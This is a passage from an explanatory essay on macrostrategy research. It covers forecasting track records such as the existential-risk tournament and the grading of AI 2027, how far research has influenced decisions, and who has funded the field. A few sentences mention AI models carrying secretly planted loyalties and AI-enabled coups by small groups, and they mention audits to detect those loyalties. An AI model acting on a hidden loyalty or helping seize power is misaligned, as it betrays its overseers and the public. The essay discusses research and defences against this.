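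The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, the question closest to existential risk. The nuclear experts gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. Their better score is weak evidence that their figures were right, because ten years without nuclear use are only about 1.09 times as likely if the true chance was 5% as they are if it was 13% (0.95 ÷ 0.87). For 50 and 100 years the two groups gave almost identical answers, around 30% and 40%, so the experts' better record doesn't help in choosing between them. Extinction forecasts are even harder to test, because people can only score them if extinction hasn't happened.

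Tetlock and colleagues also found that most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose too little over longer periods to match a steady chance. A steady 10% chance every five years, for example, comes to 41% over 25 years (1 − 0.9^5). This weakness matters for claims about centuries, because a steady risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, much higher than many people would guess.

### A tournament on existential risk

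The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, looked for a way to judge long-range forecasts without waiting a century to see who was right. If the people who are best at short-range forecasts tend to share a view of the distant future, that view might deserve more weight.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament that the institute ran in 2022. It brought together "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions, and specialists in threats such as AI and pandemics. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups had four months to debate and were rewarded for sharing their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

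The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 participants on the 38 of 172 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more badly. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on this question and three tests of language models, and specialists 24.6%.

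The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on the climate questions, which is a reason not to put more trust in their greater fear of AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the specialists by more. Perhaps specialists expect technology to move faster, which was right for AI and wrong for these two technologies. Expecting AI to improve quickly is also different from expecting it to kill people.

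Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The medians may have beaten the no-change formula, but did not beat the trend formula.

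Accuracy on short-run questions has not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust, as had been hoped. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the short questions and beliefs about each long-term risk. Three years may have been too short to reveal much, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were quite similar. More questions come due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

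Tetlock and his colleagues suggest that people from rival schools design questions together and agree beforehand how much each answer should change their minds. Macrostrategy researchers could do this for the software feedback loop. Someone who thinks r is 1.2 and someone who thinks it is 0.4 could each write down today what rate of software progress, for a given amount of research, would change their mind.

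### Grading *AI 2027*

Some researchers in the field have started to score their own predictions. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that the quantities in their scenario had progressed in 2025 at roughly 65% of the pace they predicted. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on track, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and would struggle to win many users.

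| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions into categories before averaging, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their result for METR's measure of task length depends on which forecast they use. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path they had originally published, which contained an error. Their choices are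 reasonable and openly stated, but they graded their own predictions. In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that company valuation was now about on track.

They also used the result to adjust the scenario's dates. At 65% of the original pace, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expect computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly than before, which moves the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But progress in 2025 is only weak evidence about the leap's speed, which in the scenario comes from AI systems doing AI research. In 2025, AI systems helped with coding much more than with the rest of the research.

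These predictions looked at most nine months ahead. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noticed a more awkward problem, which is that people can check revenue figures but not yet the claims about whether AI systems share their developers' aims. Both of the scenario's endings depend on those claims.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the aim of AI 2027 was to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. But a few correct details don't show that the rest will come true. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts moved later during 2025 and have since moved slightly earlier.

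Kokotajlo has also done well on a longer-range forecast, his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the post as remarkably accurate but lists some mistakes. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, which happened in late 2022, and that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which also happened in 2022. The person who wrote that praise also co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

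Five years is a long way ahead to forecast AI, and Cotra's biological anchors report, from about the same time as Kokotajlo's post, was badly wrong about software. But people remember the post because it did well. To use invented numbers, if 100 people had each written such a forecast and each had a 3% chance of looking prescient by luck, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them did. Kokotajlo's record is a reason to take his next forecast seriously, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the field is as a whole.

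### From an idea to an action

An organisation that claims influence can usually show that researchers published an idea and that somebody later acted on it. The evidence is stronger if the people who acted say they did so because of the research, but they might still have done the same thing a little later without it.

The field's best-known claim to success is its early work on AI risk. Forethought says that this work, by Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, was crucial in getting much of today's work on the subject started. The sales of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* show that it reached people, but not what they did afterwards. Allan Dafoe, a specialist in AI governance, gave some evidence of its effect in a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote that many people concerned with the long term came to AI governance through the "superintelligence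 perspective", which focuses on an AI agent vastly more capable than any human, and he named *Superintelligence* as one of several works that developed this perspective. Dafoe was close to Bostrom's institute, so he wasn't neutral, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the perspective's influence, since he was urging readers to look beyond it.

AI systems that can write, program and hold a conversation would surely have worried people even if Bostrom had never written his book. So the early researchers may deserve credit for starting the field earlier, which Ord calls an advancement, rather than for the whole field. Suppose that serious work began in 2014 because of the book and would otherwise have begun in 2019 (an invented date). If transformative AI arrives in 2030, researchers will have had 16 years to prepare instead of 11. The extra five years could matter enormously if the preparation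 is almost sufficient, and very little if preparing is hopeless or easy.

This influence may also have had a drawback. Forethought thinks that most work has focused on misaligned AI partly because the early researchers argued for working on it, and that other dangers, such as coups, have received too little attention as a result.

#### The welfare of AI systems

80,000 Hours credits Shulman and Bostrom with pioneering the idea that AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. They wrote a paper on the subject, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. "AI welfare" is now on the agenda at Anthropic, and researchers at other large AI companies are considering whether AI could be conscious.

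The order of events fits the claim, but it also fits other explanations. Philosophers had argued for decades about whether machines could have minds, and companies might have taken up the question because their chatbots talked about having feelings. Memos from the people who set up the companies' programmes, or interviews with them, would help to settle this if they showed what those people had been reading and what they would have done without it. Even if the idea did change what companies do, it may not have benefited anyone, because nobody knows whether AI systems have any welfare to protect.

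#### AI-enabled coups

The paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is recent, so its influence can be traced in more detail. Forethought says its staff are advising people at leading AI companies on some of the risks it has described, and that one staff member is working on policy proposals and ways to test AI systems for secret loyalties. It also reports that 80,000 Hours called Forethought's research one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, which places extreme concentration of power second.

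That last claim rests on what 80,000 Hours itself told Forethought, which is better than a guess. But the two organisations belong to the same small community, and the 80,000 Hours career review in turn recommends Forethought as the clearest example of the field. Their good opinions of each other show real influence, but they aren't independent evidence that the work has made anyone safer.

Two people from outside Forethought commented on its fundraising page. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the work on coups seemed to have been somewhat influential and that important people at Anthropic and DeepMind thought highly of the group. He was explaining why he had given it a grant, and he said he had not engaged much with the research. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher, wrote that Forethought's work was among the biggest influences on his own and had raised several areas of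 research that he and some of his collaborators hadn't considered or prioritised. Perez's comment is stronger evidence because he was describing a change in his own work, though he didn't say which of Forethought's papers had caused it.

Dafoe's 2020 essay warned that AI could help to create a lasting, even global, totalitarian system, so the general worry was in print five years before the paper on coups. That paper, by Davidson and his coauthors, added an account of how a small group might seize power without human supporters, and of what companies and governments could check for. If AI companies now start testing for hidden loyalties, that more specific contribution will have the best claim to credit.

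Serhat, the commenter who criticised Forethought's estimate of r, also asked what independently verifiable results would show that its research was working, and what would convince the staff that a major part of it was wrong. Publications, citations and podcast audiences don't show whether the research is working. A published company procedure that credits the paper would be some evidence, as would a government rule on buying AI from several suppliers. Stronger evidence would be an auditor using methods developed from this work to find a loyalty that a colleague had secretly planted in an AI model as a test.

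#### The United Nations and the Senate

Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about existential risk, while at the Future of Humanity Institute. According to 80,000 Hours, the UN Secretary-General's office then invited him to advise it on the subject. He contributed to a UN report that called for AI regulation, new international institutions to govern existential risks, and a laboratory to monitor long-term issues.

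The invitation followed Ord's book and concerned the same subject, which is fairly good evidence that his work led to it. His effect on the report is harder to judge, because such reports have many contributors and 80,000 Hours says only that the proposals were in keeping with many of his ideas. The book also appeared as the covid pandemic was making global disasters hard for any government to ignore. Member states still have to be persuaded to act on a recommendation before it affects anybody.

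Similarly, Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that he had testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. People who write speculative scenarios rarely get such a hearing, but it is unclear whether the senators will do anything differently as a result.

### Influential and wrong

80,000 Hours itself cites a warning that influenced governments but that it now considers wildly overblown. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which vividly described imminent global famine. President Nixon signed a law creating a commission on population growth. In India, many states required people to be sterilised before they could get water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or a pay rise. China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours calls these measures unnecessary and often very harmful.

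Governments might have adopted harsh population policies even without Ehrlich. India had run a national family planning programme since the early 1950s, and many other people were warning about population in the 1960s. His book may have made these policies easier to defend without being the main reason for them. Anyone who discounts Ehrlich's responsibility for this reason should discount claims about beneficial influence in the same way.

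The error was mainly about food production. Open Philanthropy quotes a forecast from 1980 that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was close to the true figure of about 6.1 billion. But food production grew even faster than population. A researcher today could similarly be right about the growth of computing power and wrong about its effect on society.

Specialists may also have a motive to raise alarms, since a serious threat makes their subject important. Tetlock and his colleagues expected nuclear experts to raise more false alarms than other forecasters, but they raised fewer. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. However, these experts were anonymous and had no book to promote or institute to fund.

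Ehrlich's work would have looked like a triumph if measured by its influence. One way to avoid repeating his mistake is to ask of each proposal what would be lost, and by whom, if the forecast behind it were wrong. A company that checks its AI systems for hidden loyalties loses some staff time if there are none, but a government that forces people to be sterilised because it expects a famine can't undo the harm if the famine doesn't come.

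### Answers or expertise

All these cases follow an idea from a document to a decision. Dafoe thinks that most of the benefit of AI governance research arises in another way. In his essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he starts from the decisions that company heads, diplomats, generals and others will eventually have to make about AI, and he considers research useful if it helps them decide well.

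In what Dafoe calls the product model, research is useful because it answers a specific question. Vaccine research fits this model, because its sponsors know what they want and can tell when they have it. In the field-building model, research is useful mainly because of what it does for the people involved. They learn about the problem, gain authority, meet one another and train newcomers, so that experts are available when a decision has to be made. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from these benefits rather than from the findings themselves. He thought the written results of technical safety research mattered more, but still accounted for less than half of its value.

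Dafoe's main example is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch of their dangers helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate them. But when governments negotiated in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on details that nobody could have foreseen, from quarrels over Eastern Europe to the personalities of the negotiators. The most serious plan needed scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer to write it, and a poor advocate then hurt its chances. Dafoe concludes that a detailed plan for controlling AI, written many years ahead, is almost certain to fail. It helps instead to have people who understand the subject, can adapt what they know, and have the trust of those in power.

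A funder would measure success differently under the two models. Under the product model, it can ask whether each report answered its question correctly, whether someone used the answer, and whether they would have decided differently without it. Open Philanthropy's report on consciousness does well on the last two, because it helped the organization decide to fund work on fish welfare. Under the field-building model, the funder would have to follow researchers for years, see who reached positions where their knowledge was needed, and compare them with similar people who didn't get the grant. An unread report might still count as a success if its author became a good adviser.

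The choice can change which project looks better. Suppose one project would produce a report worth 30 units and train nobody, while another would produce a report worth 10 and train several researchers. If the report is 20% of the second project's value, as Dafoe's estimate implies, that project is worth 50 in total and is better than the first. If the report is half of its value, the total is 20 and the first project is better. The two are equal if the report is a third of the second project's value. Dafoe doesn't show how he arrived at 80%, and he worked in the field whose benefits he was estimating.

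Under the field-building model, unlike the product model, supporters can defend almost any research project by saying that it built expertise, because almost any project teaches somebody something. A field can also grow large and confident around a mistake, as happened among people worried about famine in the 1960s. A funder who wants to pay for expertise therefore still has to find out whether the experts are right, for instance by asking them for forecasts about the next few years and scoring the results.

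Dafoe thinks the best way to build a field may still be for most people to focus on producing good research, just as governments award science grants on merit while hoping for wider benefits. He also expects written answers to matter more as particular problems become clearer and more urgent. In an extreme case, someone might have to draft the constitution of an important new institution, and the document itself would matter most. Even then, he thinks the drafters would rely heavily on knowledge they had never written down.

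## Who has paid for macrostrategy research, and in what forms?

Whether funders want answers or experts, they have usually had to fund other work too. Few of the grants on record were for macrostrategy research alone. Most went to institutions that also worked on biological risks, AI governance or training, so the records show what an institution received but rarely the share spent on macrostrategy.

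### Grants to the Future of Humanity Institute

Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to the institute, which add up to about $20.4 million.

| Grant | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (2016) | $115,652 | Hiring a specialist in biosecurity |
| General support (2017) | $1,995,425 | Reserves and junior staff |
| Global catastrophic risks (2018) | $12,250,810 | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy |
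| Research Scholars Programme (2020) | $1,586,224 | Hiring scholars |
| Research Scholars Programmes (2021) | $3,121,861 | Early-career researchers, over two years |
| New DPhil positions | $939,263 | Doctoral students |
| Administrative and operational support | $400,000 | Running costs |
| Economist survey | $30,000 | A survey of economists' predictions |

The 2017 grant left the institute the most freedom. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), £1 million of the £1.62 million was for reserves. The institute spent about £1 million a year and relied mostly on academic grants, which came irregularly. The grant extended its reserves from about four months of spending to sixteen. The institute could then offer someone a job before hearing about its next grant, or keep paying a researcher between grants.

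Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists macrostrategy as one of three purposes of its 2018 funding package. The package was worth up to £13.4 million over three years, but part of it depended on successful hiring. The largest parts were for a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The published description is consistent with macrostrategy receiving a tenth of the committed money, about $1.2 million, or a third, about $4.1 million.

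The three grants for scholars and doctoral students come to $5.6 million, more than a quarter of the total. They fit Dafoe's field-building model, since they paid for people who might go on to work on macrostrategy, pandemics or something else. A committee set the amount of the 2020 grant by combining its members' judgments, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*.

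In 2017 the institute had money from the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and several individuals, as well as from Open Philanthropy.

### Grants to its successors

In an appeal that set out its plans for 2026, Forethought reported raising $5.2 million in the previous twelve months from private donors and institutions. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) had both evaluated the group and recommended it to donors in their networks. Neel Nanda wrote that Open Philanthropy couldn't give to Forethought directly, for reasons he didn't think were particularly important. An endorsement is usually weaker evidence of confidence than a grant, because a grant uses money the funder could have given to something else. But if Nanda is right about the reasons, the lack of a grant is weak evidence of what the funder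 thought of the work.

More detail is available about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million in grants, some of them conditional on the recipients raising matching donations. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes these amounts for groups that do at least some macrostrategy research:

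| Group | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 |
| ACS Research | $706,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $200,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $175,000 |
| Rethink Priorities, Worldview Investigations Team | $166,000 |
| Forethought | $103,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $60,000 |
| Rethink Priorities, AI Strategy Team | $28,000 |

Forethought and Bostrom's Initiative, the two groups most clearly devoted to macrostrategy, account for about 0.5% of the round. All the groups in the table account for about 10%, though much of that money will pay for other work. The Initiative had already won an $80,000 "speculation grant", which the fund awards before its evaluators finish, so the final recommendation of $60,000 brought it no more money.

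The AI Futures Project's award was about twenty times Forethought's. The evaluators were judging what more money would achieve, and a group with other donors may need it less, so the gap doesn't mean they thought the AI Futures Project's work was twenty times as good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives a better idea of *marginal value*, the good done by the next unit of money. It estimates how the same evaluators' judgments would have divided another $5 million. The AI Futures Project would have received $20,000 and Forethought $80,000, which is 1.6% of the extra money, compared with Forethought's 0.3% of the original round.

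For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million and plans to announce its recommendations in the autumn.

### What each form of support requires a funder to judge

Small grants to individuals have also supported macrostrategy research. The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributed other people's donations, made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026. EA Funds, the grantmaking project that housed it, puts the total at just under $35 million, or about $43,000 per grant. Very few of these grants required the kind of judgment needed to fund an institute for three years.

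| Form | Example | What the funder has to judge in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A research team on the funder's own staff | Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team | Which questions matter to its decisions, and whether it would act on an unwelcome answer |
| A grant to an institute | The 2017 grant to the Future of Humanity Institute | The leader, the staff and what extra money would add |
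| A small grant to an individual | Many Long-Term Future Fund grants | One person's ability and plan |
| An essay prize | Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI worldviews contest | Which question to ask and who should judge the essays |
| Regranting | Nanda's grant to Forethought | Whose judgment to trust |

A funder pays its in-house team through payroll, so the cost doesn't appear in a list of grants. This is a reason to treat any funding total for macrostrategy as too low.

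Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 institute grant for Open Philanthropy, relied heavily on his own opinion of Bostrom. He considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far and hoped the grant would increase Bostrom's output. But Bostrom's own work was already funded, and he gave junior researchers little guidance, so Open Philanthropy suspected that more money would achieve much less than earlier funding had. It planned to ask later what the new staff had produced and whether the reserves had been useful, but none of its listed questions asked whether the institute's conclusions had turned out to be correct.

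Small grants can depend on trust as much as large ones do. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Shahar Avin $40,000 to expand his role-playing exercises on AI strategy, mainly so that he could hire a research assistant (*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision*, 2019). It cited its good opinion of his past work and recommendations from several people it trusted. That seems a sensible way to award $40,000, but it favours people whom the funder's contacts already know.

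Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe how the fund also chose among strangers. From May 2023 to March 2024 it accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19%. When its managers disagreed, they voted, and tended to favour projects that one manager loved and the others felt neutral about. They reasoned that a project one person is excited about is more likely to become a big success than one everyone mildly approves of. This approach could suit macrostrategy, where an idea such as AI-enabled coups may look odd to most people at first. It also lets through projects that only one person finds convincing, perhaps for bad reasons.

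Prize judges can read the work before they pay for it. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. A prize can attract somebody no grantmaker has heard of, but the writers take the financial risk. In a hypothetical contest where 100 equally good writers compete for a single $50,000 prize, each wins an average of $500, which won't support a year of research. Prizes therefore probably work better for one strong argument than for a long investigation.

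#### Borrowed judgment

In regranting, a funder lets someone else choose who receives the money. Nanda had a budget to give away through Manifund and chose Forethought. He relied partly on positive comments from Open Philanthropy and Longview, and on the opinions of other people he respected. He also thought large donors were unlikely to fill Forethought's funding gap. Forethought wanted enough money for 18 months of fast growth, and he thought his grant would make that more comfortable but wasn't essential.

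Nanda's endorsement depended partly on those of Open Philanthropy and Longview, so a donor should not count the three as separate evaluations. Nanda was open about this, and relying on others' judgment is a reasonable way for a busy person to give.

Ordinary donors can also delegate the choice of what to fund. Longview's grantmakers choose the recipients for a pooled fund that received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. These donors only have to decide whether they trust Longview, so few of them will ever consider macrostrategy specifically.

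The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a more elaborate method, the S-Process. Each evaluator estimates how much good successive amounts of money would do at each organisation. Suppose an evaluator scores the first $100,000 for group A at 10, the second $100,000 for A at 3, and the first $100,000 for group B at 5. That evaluator would split $200,000 equally between the groups, because the second $100,000 for A scores lower than the first for B. Tallinn, the donor, states how much he wants to defer to each evaluator, and software combines the answers. He could also make some final adjustments. The method shows where evaluators disagree, but its results can't be more accurate than the scores they enter.

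A new platform, Lightcone Commons, uses the same process for several donors at once. Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says the platform's first round should distribute $15 million to $25 million from donors including Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A commenter on the announcement warned that in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money, but thought this acceptable as long as everybody recognised it.

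The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund also exposed a disagreement about who should make these judgments. The fund had mostly used part-time grantmakers who spent the rest of their time doing research or running organisations. The manager who announced the closure doubted that full-time grantmakers develop deep enough views to back important but unpopular ideas. He thought the difficulty of noticing underrated considerations was a bigger obstacle to spending billions well than a lack of time to read applications. EA Funds has nevertheless chosen a full-time team for the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, partly to answer applicants quickly.

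EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million. It lists a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000, which would suit an individual macrostrategy researcher better than an institute. It will consider work on flourishing futures and digital sentience, but expects both to make up a small minority of its grants.

### How large are these sums?

The share of all AI safety spending that goes to macrostrategy is hard to estimate, because AI companies pay for much of the technical work through their own payrolls and funders classify their grants differently. The available comparisons are with the spending of particular funders.

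*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI funding in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round at about $29 million. The $163,000 for Forethought and the Macrostrategy Research Initiative is less than 0.6% of that, which makes macrostrategy look almost unfunded. Forethought's $5.2 million from all its donors equals about 18% of the $29 million and is better evidence of what researchers have to spend. However, the 18% is not a share of AI safety spending, because it compares one group's whole income with one donor's grants.

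Multiplying the number of researchers by the cost of each also gives a rough estimate of the field's annual cost. If 60 people did dedicated macrostrategy research and each cost $250,000 a year including overheads (both figures are invented), the field would cost $15 million a year.

### Money from the AI companies

That cost would be tiny compared with the new donations some people expect. Ransohoff valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May 2026 (*The third wave of American philanthropy*, 2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company generously matches its employees' donations. The Next Web reports that Ransohoff put the combined philanthropic assets of the foundation, the founders and the employees at roughly $370 billion.

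Much of this wealth is in shares, which the owners could sell more easily after a stock-market listing. How much they would then give each year is very uncertain. Giving 10% of the $370 billion in assets would come to $37 billion, and EA Funds cites Ransohoff's range of $37 billion to $100 billion. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that wealthy people have historically given only about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, despite public campaigns to persuade them to give more. At that rate, the $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year.

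The historical rate may be too pessimistic, because the foundation exists to give money away and the founders have made a public pledge. However, they could keep a pledge to give away 80% eventually and still give very little in the next few years. The value of the shares could also change greatly before anybody sells them.

Even at the lowest rate, the invented figure of $15 million for the whole field would be about 0.4% of the annual total. Whether macrostrategy researchers get that much depends on what the new donors want. EA Funds says Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to go towards making the arrival of advanced AI go well, which could include macrostrategy. By contrast, a technology entrepreneur and the leader of a job-training charity argue in Fortune (2026) that AI wealth could help Americans who face rising costs and overstretched services.

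A funder that expects to have more money can spend it on causes very different from macrostrategy. Coefficient Giving recently increased its 2026 commitment to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected future giving to grow. The additional $825 million is more than 150 times what Forethought raised in a year.

EA Funds thinks that donors will soon have more money to give than existing organisations can use. It wants to make small grants now so that there are more organisations to fund when larger donors arrive, and it notes that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether somebody can try out an idea. The shortage could be severe in macrostrategy, because a field with only dozens of dedicated researchers can't double its staff quickly without hiring people who have never done the work. But Forethought wrote in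 its appeal that its applicants had impressed it, and that it expected to hire at least three researchers and possibly more, depending partly on funding.

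## Why have funders been cautious?

A lack of money doesn't fully explain why macrostrategy research has stayed so small. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that since about 2015 the funder had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money in this area as quickly as it wanted. Muehlhauser, who was giving his own views rather than his employer's, blamed three bottlenecks.

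### The three bottlenecks

One reason for funders' caution was a lack of suitable people. Open Philanthropy wanted to make the grants that would help most by the standards of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority. Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people in the world were mainly longtermists. In a 2019 survey, 40% of effective altruists prioritized the long-term future, and a separate estimate counted about 6,500 active effective altruists, which implies about 2,600 longtermists among them. By comparison, the United States alone had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. Even fewer people were longtermists who also had the skills for AI governance.

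Most of the money therefore went to people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, weren't longtermists. That can work well when a funder knows what it wants them to achieve, but Open Philanthropy often didn't, and this lack of strategic clarity was another bottleneck. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with experienced people, and found very little agreement about which ones would do more good than harm. They didn't even agree on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He suspected there was less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had become experienced enough to have a view.

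Grantmakers call this problem *sign uncertainty*: they don't know whether an action does good or harm on balance. It can rule out a grant that would otherwise look attractive. Suppose a funder requires an expected value of at least 40 units (the numbers here are invented). A project with a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing nothing has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. If failure would instead do 100 units of harm, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, which isn't enough. The project would qualify if further research raised the funder's confidence in success to 75%, since its expected value would then be 50, but if the research lowered that confidence to 50%, the expected value would fall to zero.

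Open Philanthropy also aimed to recommend only grants above a certain expected benefit per dollar. When it couldn't find any, it could use the money in another area or save it for later.

The remaining bottleneck was that Muehlhauser found it hard to turn strategic questions into projects that outsiders could do. People approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they have in mind. For example, an economist studying AI's effect on employment would probably estimate wages and job losses over the next decade. A macrostrategy researcher might want to know whether rulers would still depend on their citizens' work, which affects how easily a small group could seize power. Even an excellent report from the economist could leave that question unanswered.

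Each bottleneck made the others harder to remove. Because there were so few longtermists, Open Philanthropy needed to fund other people, but it needed clearer goals to do so. Research might have clarified its goals, but there were too few longtermists to do that research, and outsiders found it hard to do.

#### "Several people have tried this"

Open Philanthropy funded research into which goals were worth pursuing, and Muehlhauser encouraged some readers to attempt it. But he warned that he and others had been trying for years, and it wasn't clear that they had much improved strategic clarity or agreement. He named some work that had helped a little, including Cotra's report on AI timelines, a series on the semiconductor supply chain, and *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson. The value of a goal depended on many factors, but researchers had studied only a few in depth. It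 was very hard to produce work that was likely to be correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to act on.

In most cases he advised people to study many relevant subjects first, discuss them with experienced researchers, and work in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. That could take most of a decade. As a quicker alternative, he suggested answering a narrow question chosen by someone with more of this experience, even without fully understanding why it mattered.

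The warning surprised one reader, who thought that almost nobody had attempted this work. The reader argued that a serious attempt would surely have left some trace, such as a list of plausible goals or an exercise in building consensus. If almost nobody had tried, the lack of progress was weak evidence about whether progress was possible. Muehlhauser was better placed to know what people had tried in private, but private attempts gave other researchers little to build on.

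### What a survey could and couldn't settle

The following year Open Philanthropy funded Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which was close to what the reader had looked for. In October and November 2022, researchers wrote to 229 people they believed knew the field well, and 107 (47%) replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and could suggest others. They also described their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity might get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results. Finally, they said how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and when they expected transformative AI.

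The public announcement gives no figure for how much the respondents agreed. Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate summary, with a policy on how readers may share them. Public evidence of disagreement about goals therefore still comes largely from the accounts of people like Muehlhauser.

Experts agree much more about what AI companies should do. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, asked 51 experts about 50 safety and governance practices for its *New Survey*, published in 2023. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that companies developing very capable AI should adopt a given practice. For some practices, including checks for dangerous capabilities before release and outside audits, 98% agreed.

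These results are consistent with what Muehlhauser found. Someone who wants AI to arrive quickly and someone who wants to delay it can both favour audits, since audits seem unlikely to do much harm and could help in either case. They would disagree about a treaty to slow AI down. Further research on goals therefore seems more useful for deciding about the treaty than about audits.

Even complete survey results couldn't show how much research the field needs. If the 107 people disagreed strongly, that would show that important questions were open, but not that research could answer them. Agreement might come from relying on the same few documents. One critic thought it was worthwhile to find good intermediate goals but considered a survey the wrong way to do it. The critic wanted researchers to start from the final aim, such as avoiding extinction, work backwards to what would have to happen,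 and ask others to criticize the result. A survey could still help people in the field learn what their colleagues believed.

The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* also dated quickly. A co-author commented that events since the survey, starting with ChatGPT, had greatly changed the work to be done and opened up opportunities for policy, and thought readers would now notice odd omissions.

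By 2023, Muehlhauser had become more willing to name goals. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, he wrote that much had changed since his earlier doubts, and listed 12 goals for American policy that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. He warned that he might easily change his mind. Macrostrategy researchers do not deserve all the credit for this shift, because Muehlhauser had expected in 2021 that some clarity would come simply from seeing how things turned out.

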